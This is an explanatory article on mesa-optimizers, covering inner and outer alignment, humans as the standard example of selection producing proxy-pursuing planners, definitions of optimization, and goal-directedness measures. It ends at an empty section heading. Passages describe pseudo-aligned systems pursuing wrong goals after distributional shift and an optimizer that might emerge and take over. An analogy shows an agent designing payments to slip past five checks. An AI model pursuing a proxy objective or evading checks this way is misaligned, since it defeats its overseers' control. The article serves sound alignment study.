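# What a mesa-optimizer is, and why humans pursuing proxies for reproduction are the standard example

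## Being optimized and being an optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that was itself produced by an optimization process. The term comes from AI safety research, where the concern is that training a machine-learning model for one purpose might produce a model that pursues a different one. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured those who left more descendants, yet people pursue food, sex, status and company, and many choose to have few children or none. The idea depends on distinguishing what a system was selected to do from what it tries to do. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep liquid in a bottle, but it doesn't try to do anything, so it is optimized without being an optimizer.

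A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes and materials for something that would. The cap itself doesn't search for anything. If someone drills a hole in the side of the bottle, the cap stays where it is while the water runs out. The example comes from Daniel Filan's 2018 blog post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, in which Filan gives Abram Demski between half and all of the credit for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the word "mesa-optimizer", made the example widely known.

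Compare a program that plans car journeys. It generates candidate routes, estimates how long each would take and returns the quickest. Close a road on its map and it returns a different route. The program has a set of options to go through and a stored standard for ranking them, and the cap has neither. Hubinger and colleagues build their definition on exactly this. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like, looking for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. (An objective function is a rule that gives each option a number.)

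The definition, which other researchers dispute, concerns the algorithm a system runs, not the results it gets. A neural network that labels photographs makes few errors because training reduced them, but it generally computes a label without testing alternatives against a goal. The learning algorithm that trained it is an optimizer, since it searches for settings of the network's parameters that reduce error. Filan later described the outlook behind his post as the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. On that view, you can't tell whether a system is an optimizer just by watching its behavior, however purposeful it looks.

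### Two optimizers, three objectives

In ordinary machine learning, the obvious optimizer is the learning algorithm. Programmers specify an objective, and the algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Many of the networks it produces will resemble the photograph labeller, but a network could also run a planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the plan with the best one. Engineers have deliberately built such networks, including TreeQN, a game-playing system that does a tree search over its own internal representation of the game. The 2019 paper is about the case where nobody builds in a planner but training produces one anyway, because planning helps with the task. The trained network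 is then a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer sits a level below the base optimizer, while a meta-optimizer sits a level above and tunes it.

A mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, if that network happens to run an optimization algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a small agent that has grown inside the network and taken control. Nor does the base optimizer have to be an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper. Gradient descent, for example, is a simple procedure that makes no decisions.

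Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, and the base optimizer does not inspect it either. In symbols, and on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. The left-hand expression describes training, which picks parameters by how well the resulting policy does on the base objective. The right-hand expression describes the network, which follows whatever policy does best by its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behavior it produces. So two networks that act alike throughout training get the same score, even if only one has a mesa-objective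 that matches the base objective.

The third objective is the one an observer would infer from the system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call it the behavioral objective and define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring the goal that would explain observed behavior. Every object trivially has a behavioral objective. The bottle cap's is "behave like a bottle cap", which fits whatever the cap does and so is useless for prediction. An optimizer's behavioral objective is more likely to be informative, because the optimizer's actions push the world in some consistent direction.

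A hypothetical maze shows how the three can differ. Suppose programmers train an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. The base objective gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rival objective gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two scores always match in the training mazes, so an observer who watched every run could not tell which objective the agent was pursuing. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may walk to a blue door, in which case its goal carried over. It may wander aimlessly, having learned nothing that transfers. Or it may go efficiently to the red objects in maze after maze, in which case it has kept its skill at mazes but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

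Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across the conditions it may meet later, and robustly aligned if they also agree under those later conditions. The change from red doors to blue is a distributional shift, which means that conditions now differ from those in training. After such a shift, the mesa-objective is a better guide than the base objective to what the system will do, because the base objective plays no further part in computing its actions once training has ended. The maze agent has a mesa-objective only if it plans its routes. An agent with a trained reflex for turning towards red could make the same mistake without having an internal goal.

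The inner alignment problem is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is getting the base objective to match what the programmers wanted. If they wanted an agent that finds its way out of buildings but rewarded it for reaching doors, an agent that walks into broom cupboards has an outer alignment problem, because it is doing what it was rewarded for. The agent that collects red objects has an inner alignment problem, because it pursues a different objective from the one it was rewarded for.

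### Natural selection as the base optimizer

Organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their traits, and random mutations introduce variants. Variants that lead their bearers to leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations these changes accumulate into eyes, immune systems and appetites. An organism's fitness is, roughly, its expected number of offspring. But relatives share genes, so a gene can also spread by making its bearer help kin. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* puts at ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins. Suppose helping means forgoing one child and gives the recipient three more. Selection favours helping a sister,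 because ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, but not a cousin, because ⅛ × 3 = 0.375. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would die for "two brothers or eight cousins", as Rubin (2024) retells in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*; those are the numbers at which the gain, weighted by relatedness, equals the loss. An organism's inclusive fitness counts the offspring it causes: its own in full and its relatives' in proportion to *r*. It leaves out offspring the organism has only because others helped it, since counting the same offspring twice gives wrong predictions, as Wild and West (2026) show in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. Researchers still dispute how general Hamilton's rule is, though van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reports a consensus that it works where fitness effects are linear and independent.

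Animals don't have to do this calculation. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will mostly feed its own young, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, cuckoos exploit this disposition to get their young fed by other birds. Selection favoured the disposition because of its effect on kin, even though the bird is responding to whatever is in its nest.

With that in place, the human case lines up with the maze like this:

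| Term | Maze agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | the training algorithm | natural selection |
| Base objective | reach a door | inclusive fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | the trained agent, if it plans | the human brain |
| Mesa-objective | possibly "reach something red" | food, resources, community, mates and so on |
| Conditions of selection | mazes with red doors | ancestral environments |
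| Changed conditions | blue doors, red objects | modern life |

Most organisms contain no mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues write that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. These goals generally don't include the frequency of their own genes in the population, which is much harder to aim at than food or mates. So people can put their ingenuity into plans that do badly at spreading their genes. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a "possible" example. Data on families would be needed to show whether such decisions really lower fitness, and by how much.

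Outer alignment has no counterpart in the human case because it compares the base objective with what the programmers intended, and natural selection had no programmers. The human case therefore illustrates only inner misalignment. Saying that selection has an "objective" is shorthand for the fact that some variants reproduce more than others.

### The idea before 2019

In the 1980s many researchers who studied behavior treated animals and people as if they were striving to maximize fitness in their present surroundings. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species might express a single underlying rule, something like maximizing the number of offspring one rears to maturity. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides attacked this view in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They argued that feedback in evolution looks a little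 like goal-seeking in an organism, which tempts people to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's own. Past selection built the mechanisms that now produce behavior, and any behavior that still promotes fitness does so either by luck or because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter.

Two years later, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) put the point in its lasting form in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, writing that individual organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximizers would ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism fitted the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene. They allowed that some evolved mechanisms probably do seek goals, but only immediate ones such as "stay warm" or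 "protect your infant". They thought a goal like "maximize your fitness" was probably impossible to build into any computational system, a view that other evolutionists of the time did not share.

The idea of an adaptation-executer is close to the later idea of a mesa-optimizer, but an adaptation-executer need not search for anything. A plant is one, for example. Humans are candidate mesa-optimizers because some of their adaptations give them goals and others let them plan how to reach those goals.

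Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, took the phrase as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which uses taste buds as its example. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and liking their taste led people to calories. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, but taste buds haven't changed, so people still make plans to get chocolate. According to Yudkowsky, they then put on weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, though he cites no figures for the effects on dating or children. He also claims that nobody trying to maximize their genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is surely too strong, since one cookie has almost no effect on how many descendants a person has. The example does connect being optimized with being an optimizer, though, because taste buds shaped by evolution can't plan,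 but they make people want sugar and fat, and people then plan how to get them.

Writers extended the idea from people to machines in stages. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* cites a similar idea in Wei Dai's December 2003 message to the SL4 mailing list. The fuller statement is *Optimization daemons* on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas. The wiki dates this entry to "probably" 2016, and Hubinger and colleagues attribute it to Yudkowsky. It argues that a system optimized heavily enough may become an optimizer itself, a "daemon" of the process that made it. On this account, humans are the daemons of natural selection. Their goals at first tracked reproductive fitness well. Then brains began to create and share ideas, human abilities grew quickly, and in the new circumstances the old goals no longer tracked fitness reliably. The entry also imagines an advanced AI that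 heavily optimizes some part of itself until a daemon emerges, takes over, and tries to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace this vocabulary because they thought it potentially misleading. The term "daemon" came from discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. It also suggested optimizers that were powerful or at odds with their makers, whereas a mesa-optimizer may be weak or perfectly aligned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had supported the research, conceded in its announcement, *New paper*, that the distinction between the objective a system is selected for and the one it pursues "isn't new". The 2019 paper added a more careful analysis, including the separate question of when a trained system would be an optimizer at all.

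"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses humans as an example, but a footnote cautions that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that the comparison should not be expected to hold up under intense scrutiny. Hubinger and colleagues offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. An analogy can teach the vocabulary without being evidence about neural networks. An existence proof is a stronger claim, since it means that at least once a blind process of selection on one criterion has produced something that plans for other ends. One case is enough to prove that, though we can't estimate from it how often gradient descent would do the same. The proof also works only if human brains count as optimizers, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

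## What counts as an optimizer

Under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. A chess program with tree search qualifies. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own replies to those. It then scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move with the best outcome it can force. A programmer could point to both the search and the objective, which is the scoring rule, in the code.

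A plant meets neither condition. Its stem bends towards a window because the shaded side grows faster, and it never compares one way of growing with another. A trained image classifier doesn't meet the search condition either. It gives every label a score and returns the label with the highest score. This looks a little like search, but the classifier computes all the scores together in a single pass.

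### Humans and natural selection

Humans meet the search condition some of the time. Someone with debts on three credit cards may work out several repayment plans and choose the cheapest. The same person brushes her teeth, drives to work and says "fine, thanks" without considering alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues likewise attribute human behavior partly to heuristics and partly to goal-directed optimization in the brain.

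The other condition is more doubtful. The 2019 paper mentions an objective function "stored in the human brain" but gives no evidence that the brain stores one. While the woman with the debts compares plans, her goal is to pay as little interest as possible. Next week she may spend her savings on a trip to see a friend. To predict both choices from a single objective, you would need to know how much money she would trade for time with friends, and she may have no settled rate. If she has none, treating her as the maximizer of one fixed function will lead to wrong predictions. It is safer to claim only that her brain represents some goal whenever she plans. On that claim, people are optimizers some of the time, and their objectives change. This is enough for the human example, because people do plan for food, status and company.

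Natural selection has the opposite problem. It tries out variants, and those that reproduce more become common, which is at least something like search. But nothing in the process represents fitness. Gradient descent works from a formula that someone wrote into a program, whereas no gene, organism or environment contains a rule that scores organisms by their descendants. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes natural selection. It then excludes humans as mesa-optimizers too, since a mesa-optimizer needs a base optimizer. The example survives only on a looser reading, where a base optimizer is any process that keeps some systems and discards others according to how they perform. (Whether fitness is natural selection's goal in any sense is a separate dispute.)

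### Judging a system by its results

An alternative is to define an optimizer by what it achieves. A system then optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan wrote his bottle-cap post to argue against definitions of this type. He admits that the cap is not a very compelling counterexample, because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal does, so he adds a second example, his liver. Under this definition, his liver optimizes his bank balance, because without it he would die and earn nothing, and it's hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him much richer.

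All five cases pass this test for some objective. Plants raise the number of seeds, classifiers the number of correct labels, chess programs the number of wins, people their own incomes, and natural selection the number of well-adapted organisms. The test can also exclude real optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapts a type of thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which a person chooses to do something she would have done anyway. For example, a chess team that keeps an identical copy of its program in reserve would win just as often without the original. The original therefore fails the test, even though it searches for good moves.

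Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's internal details, so that someone could tell from an algorithm's source code whether it optimizes. By that standard, the chess program should count and the classifier should not. He calls evolution "sort of an optimisation process". Plants and people have no source code, and he offers no finished definition to apply to them. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

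### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* also starts from outcomes, but adds a requirement. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and it still does so if something disturbs it on the way. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (*x*² − 2)². The slope of that function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and the program repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate:

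$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Starting from 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising towards 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back towards 1.414. Starting from −1, the program heads for minus the square root of 2, so Flint isn't quite right that the initial guess can be any number. His general account allows for this, because in it every optimizing system reaches its target only from a limited range of starting states.

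A tree qualifies because it grows towards full size from a seed or sapling and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint also qualifies, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A feed-forward network that identifies faces does not qualify. Flint doesn't discuss chess programs, but a strong one reaches winning positions from many starting points against an opponent who is trying to stop it. Natural selection is a less clear case. Flint calls life on Earth an optimizing system in passing but doesn't specify its target states, and evolution has no obvious end state.

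For Flint, the optimizing system is the whole tree and its surroundings, or the builders together with the house. He thinks asking which part does the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That seems reasonable for trees, but it makes his definition hard to use for mesa-optimization, where researchers want to know whether one part, the trained network, has its own objective. In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer also objects that the definition covers bacteria and runaway global warming, which are very different risks from AI. The reviewer proposes requiring learning as well, meaning that an agent can steer towards its goal in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

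### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 paper, which he thought had covered only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile steering toward its target, gets only one attempt, so it has to use its sensors to correct its course as it goes.

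A thermostat is a simple controller, and Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by running an internal selection process. People do something similar when they plan. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, which draws a related distinction, groups human planning with Google Maps' pathfinder because both search a model of the world, while a thermostat or a missile acts on the world directly. Once trained, an image classifier seems to be neither a selector nor a controller, because it doesn't try out options and its labels don't steer anything.

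Demski calls natural selection "obviously" a selection process. One commenter compared it with Demski's own list of four features and found only one clear match: each variant gets direct feedback. The commenter objected that natural selection can't try arbitrary options, because it can only modify existing organisms. A variant's success also depends on earlier variants, since they make up much of its environment, and there is no final output that the earlier steps only prepare for. Demski had partly anticipated this, and ends the essay by saying he is probably still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control.

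The distinction exposes a weakness in the 2019 definition, which requires both a stored objective and search. Some systems have only one. A thermostat stores a target temperature but never searches. Demski suggests that a missile could go further by tracking its target in a simple model of the world and calculating its course from a formula, still without any search. Natural selection does something like search but has no stored objective.

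### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can often predict a system by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want and how it would then act. He called this the intentional stance. According to *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), Dennett justified the stance in 1987 by its usefulness for prediction, and in 1991 tied it to real patterns in the system's behavior.

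The stance works well for people and chess programs. If you leave your queen undefended, you can expect the program to take it, even if you know nothing about its code. Saying that a plant "wants" light predicts little more than that it will bend towards a window, and saying that a classifier "wants" to be right doesn't help predict which photographs it will get wrong. Biologists can find it somewhat useful to imagine that natural selection "wants" descendants, but the phrase also suggests foresight, which natural selection lacks.

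Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what follows when the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, if it is useful to ascribe agency to a system, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. If so, a successful prediction can't show which of several goals the system has. Filan objects to definitions that count something as an optimizer only when mechanical prediction is impractical. Someone who has the source code can compute the behavior mechanically, so for that person the system would no longer be an optimizer.

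The table applies all five tests to the five cases. Some entries extend a test to cases that its proponents don't discuss.

| Case | Search plus stored objective (2019) | Better results than without it | Reaches a target despite disturbance | Selection or control | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | no | yes | yes | control | slightly useful |
| Image classifier | no | yes | no | neither, after training | little use |
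| Chess program with tree search | yes | yes | yes, against an opponent | control, with selection inside | very useful |
| Human | some of the time | yes | yes | control, with selection when planning | very useful |
| Natural selection | search, but no stored objective | yes | unclear | selection, though disputed | sometimes useful |

### Why look inside at all?

Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, and an observer can write one down for any other system in the same way. Let *s* be a situation and *a* an action:

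$$U(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system does } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A chess program maximizes this function perfectly, but you can't specify the function until you know what the program will do. An observer can insist on a simpler objective, such as "win at chess", but several simple objectives may fit everything the system has done so far.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger argued that researchers need a description of what an optimizer looks like inside before they can estimate how often training will produce one. If a network that plans and a network that runs on rules of thumb behave identically in training, which one training produces depends on training's inductive biases, which act on the networks' internals and favor some networks over others that score equally well.

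Internal search is also the reason to expect a mesa-objective to keep predicting behavior after a distributional shift. A chess program that searches can score its options and pick the best even in a position nobody has reached before, while a program that only looks up memorized replies will have no move to play. One of Hubinger's co-authors gave this defense of the 2019 definition in a reply to *Selection vs Control*, but with "fairly low confidence", because a controller might also behave coherently in a wide range of conditions. Trees, for example, cope with many kinds of damage without planning. The 2019 paper says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The co-author added that a purely behavioral distinction would be better, since behavior is what causes harm, but that the team had failed to find one. This co-author's biggest worry about whether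 concerns over mesa-optimizers were legitimate was that the concepts were vague.

### Systems that optimize only some of the time

Some critics think the term "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow to be useful. They point out that very little human behavior comes from explicit search, so a definition based on search describes people poorly and may describe neural networks poorly too.

One reply is that a system can be dangerous even if it optimizes only occasionally. Consider an accountant who does honest work all day and spends half an hour each evening planning how to embezzle. "Embezzlement-maximizer" would be an absurd description of her life as a whole. But suppose her firm has five independent checks, each of which catches 90% of irregular payments. Only one in 100,000 innocent mistakes gets past all five. A payment she has designed around the weaknesses of all five will get through far more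 often, and half an hour a day may be enough time to design it. So for safety, it matters whether explicit pursuit of the wrong goal explains any substantial part of a system's behavior, even if not all of it.

This answers the complaint about people and about networks that sometimes search. It doesn't cover a network that never searches but still skilfully pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. Researchers who looked inside such a network for a stored objective might find none and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

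### Measuring goal-directedness

More recent work is mostly about measuring how goal-directed a system is. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure based on Dennett's idea. By their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the system is optimizing that objective. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze scores high for the objective of reaching the cheese, while one that turns at random gets the minimum score.

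Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their cases are not very troubling, such as a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so the best it can do is nothing. They concede that the 2024 measure may already handle this case. Their point about granularity is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger, and the same run fits all of these goals. An experimenter can swap the cheese for other foods, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That is probably right, but a model that has fitted the mouse's behavior in fifty altered mazes is still a better guide to its behavior in a new one than a model that has fitted it in a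 single maze.

A low score might also mean that a system lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) accounts for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its measured capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. Suppose a model stacks blocks into a tower 8 units high, random stacking would reach 2, and the model's measured skills should allow 10. On a linear scale it scores (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1 with a poor tower. However, the method measures only how hard a model tries at an assigned task, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test.

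Other researchers use graded levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The lowest level for purpose is "no goal representation", but the test assesses purpose through behavior, such as whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree, and lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things mathematicians could still contribute.

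In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal representations. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as you would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it.

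The model may have acquired a preference for keys, or it may have predicted that it would need the key, because the prompt had explained what keys and doors do. Only about 3% of its moves in those runs were suboptimal, so there is little evidence of a preference. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small models that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, which is evidence that it represents where the goal is and what it will do next. Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer must also compare possible plans and rank them by an objective it represents, and the decoded map doesn't show that the model does either.

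## A model of when selection produces an optimizer

Natural selection produced planning in humans but not in plants. Gradient descent could likewise produce a network that searches or one that relies on fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a small mathematical model of when a base optimizer will favor a system that searches. The model treats optimization as a quantity that the base optimizer can either supply in advance or leave to the finished system.

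### Measuring optimization in bits

Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings and only one of them opens a safe. Someone who rules out half the settings has supplied one bit of optimization, and someone who halves the set ten times has found the right setting and supplied ten bits. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* extends this to any ranked set of outcomes:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

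*Towards Measures of Optimisation* calculates that getting the second-best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. For gradient descent, the outcomes are settings of a network's parameters. If one setting in a million gives an error as low as the trained network's, training supplied about 20 bits. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate this number for most real problems.

Optimization can happen when a system is built or when it runs. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue optimized it once, when they built it, but Deep Blue had to optimize its moves in every game. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimization, regardless of when the optimization happens. For tic-tac-toe, a few fixed rules are enough, so training doesn't need to produce a system that searches.

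### Dividing up the budget

In the model, the base optimizer has a budget of *P* bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The system it produces will face *N* situations, and each one needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer can tune the system's responses directly, but then it has to divide its bits among all *N* situations. Or it can build a system that does *x* bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. Building that ability costs *f*(*x*) bits, and whatever is left goes on tuning. Each situation then gets

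$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that the base optimizer ends up at the *x* that makes this total as large as possible, with *f*(*x*) no greater than *P*. (Neither natural selection nor gradient descent literally plans a budget.)

The *x* isn't divided by *N* because the system searches only in the situation it is in. The base optimizer has to use *N* bits to give every situation one more bit by tuning. Adding search is therefore better than more tuning as long as the next bit of search takes fewer than *N* bits to build.

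As an invented example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. As the amount of search *x* increases, *f*(*x*) rises at a rate of 2*x*, which equals *N* when *x* = *N*/2. Since *x*² can't exceed 10,000, *x* can't exceed 100.

| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Cost of building search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
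| 20 | 10 | 100 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two situations, inner search adds only half a bit to a total of 5,000. With 200, it doubles the total, and the whole budget goes to building it. With 2,000, a system that searches still gets 100 bits in each situation, while tuning alone would supply only 5. Diversity lowers the total with or without search, but much more without it.

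### What the example depends on

In this example, the first bit of search requires only one bit, so some search is always worth having. A real search procedure probably needs several working parts before it is any use. Suppose those parts take up 900 bits before the system can search at all. Then search isn't worth having until there are more than 60 situations, at which point the best *x* jumps from 0 to 30. Diversity still favors search, but the best *x* no longer increases gradually.

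The situations also have to be completely different from each other. If 200 situations fall into four kinds, and a single policy works for all the situations of a given kind, *N* is really 4. Tuning alone then supplies 2,500 bits per situation, and search adds only one more bit. Hubinger and colleagues concede that *N* is somewhat vague, because an environment can vary in its details while keeping the same broad features.

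The model also assumes that *f* is independent of *N*, on the grounds that a search procedure looks the same wherever it is used. When Hubinger and colleagues posted this part of the paper to a forum, one commenter called that "blatantly false". Search is often much easier if the searcher can exploit the structure of a particular kind of problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way streets is easy if no route ever loops back, but hard in general. A searcher that must handle more kinds of problem may therefore be harder to build. The reply was that this difficulty only needs to be relatively independent of the environment. Since *f* is unknown for both brains and neural networks, we can't use the model to settle this or to work out how much diversity is enough.

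Finally, the formula counts every bit of inner search as a contribution to the base objective. A system that searches skilfully for ways to achieve a proxy would contribute less whenever the proxy and the base objective favoured different outcomes.

### Compression

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument applies even when there is only one situation. Suppose the task is to get through one maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering two ways on. A list of turns takes 10,000 bits to write down. A procedure such as "take a corridor you haven't tried, and at a dead end go back to the last junction that has one" stays the same length however large the maze is. If the base optimizer favors short descriptions, it might produce a procedure that solves every maze, even though it trained on only one. In a maze with five junctions, the list would be shorter than the procedure. And if someone labeled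 photographs at random, no procedure could compress the labels.

But a short program can be very slow. Ivan Vendrov makes this objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He suggests that the shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it until it is in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. A neural network typically has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses on search can't be used to run better rules of thumb. Vendrov thinks gradient descent's preference for short descriptions, if it has one, is far too weak to make up for this. He makes an exception for randomized mazes, which have few regularities for rules of thumb to exploit.

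John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that efficient search doesn't have to try one complete plan after another. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle can first work out how to get to Sacramento, using the same method they would use for the whole trip. Some rules of thumb also help with many goals. Vendrov would not call this reasoning very search-like, so their disagreement is partly about the word "search". But Wentworth's point still weakens the objection, because a searcher that considers few options needs much less computation.

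The balance between length and speed depends on how heavily the base optimizer penalizes each. Penalizing length favors search, because a search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Penalizing running time favors responses worked out in advance. One standard way to combine them is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes. It scores a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time:

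$$\text{cost} = \text{length in bits} + \log_2(\text{number of steps})$$

A 1,000-bit search program that runs for a billion steps has a total penalty of about 1,030. A million-bit list of answers that takes 1,000 steps to consult has a total penalty of about 1,000,010. Running time adds so little to the penalty that the search program's total is still far lower. A limit of 1,000 steps would rule out the search program.

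Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logical operations, so its size limits how much it can compute. The idea comes from an earlier forum post, *Open question*, which asked whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons". Hubinger later gave a reason to doubt it in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. For some tasks, the fastest solution might be to run a learning algorithm and then use whatever it finds. The minimal circuit for such a task would contain that algorithm, which could produce an optimizer with the wrong goal. Penalizing computation would then not guarantee that mesa-optimizers are avoided.

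### Getting there by small steps

Even if search would perform best, the base optimizer has to be able to find it. Gradient descent and natural selection both work by small changes, so they need a path on which nearly every step is an improvement. Search is hard to reach this way because a system that can list its options but can't predict their results gains little from the list. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of the search algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves, so a base optimizer could stop at good rules of thumb.

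The type of system also matters, since a table that stores a separate answer for every input can't become a mesa-optimizer however long it trains. Memory makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, because a system that can save intermediate results can spread a long search over many steps. The presence of people may also make one more likely, since people plan, and a system that predicts their actions may need to learn to plan, an ability it can then use for itself. Designers can make a mesa-optimizer less likely by training systems on narrow tasks, or by writing the search procedure themselves so that the network has less need to learn one.

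### Plants and humans

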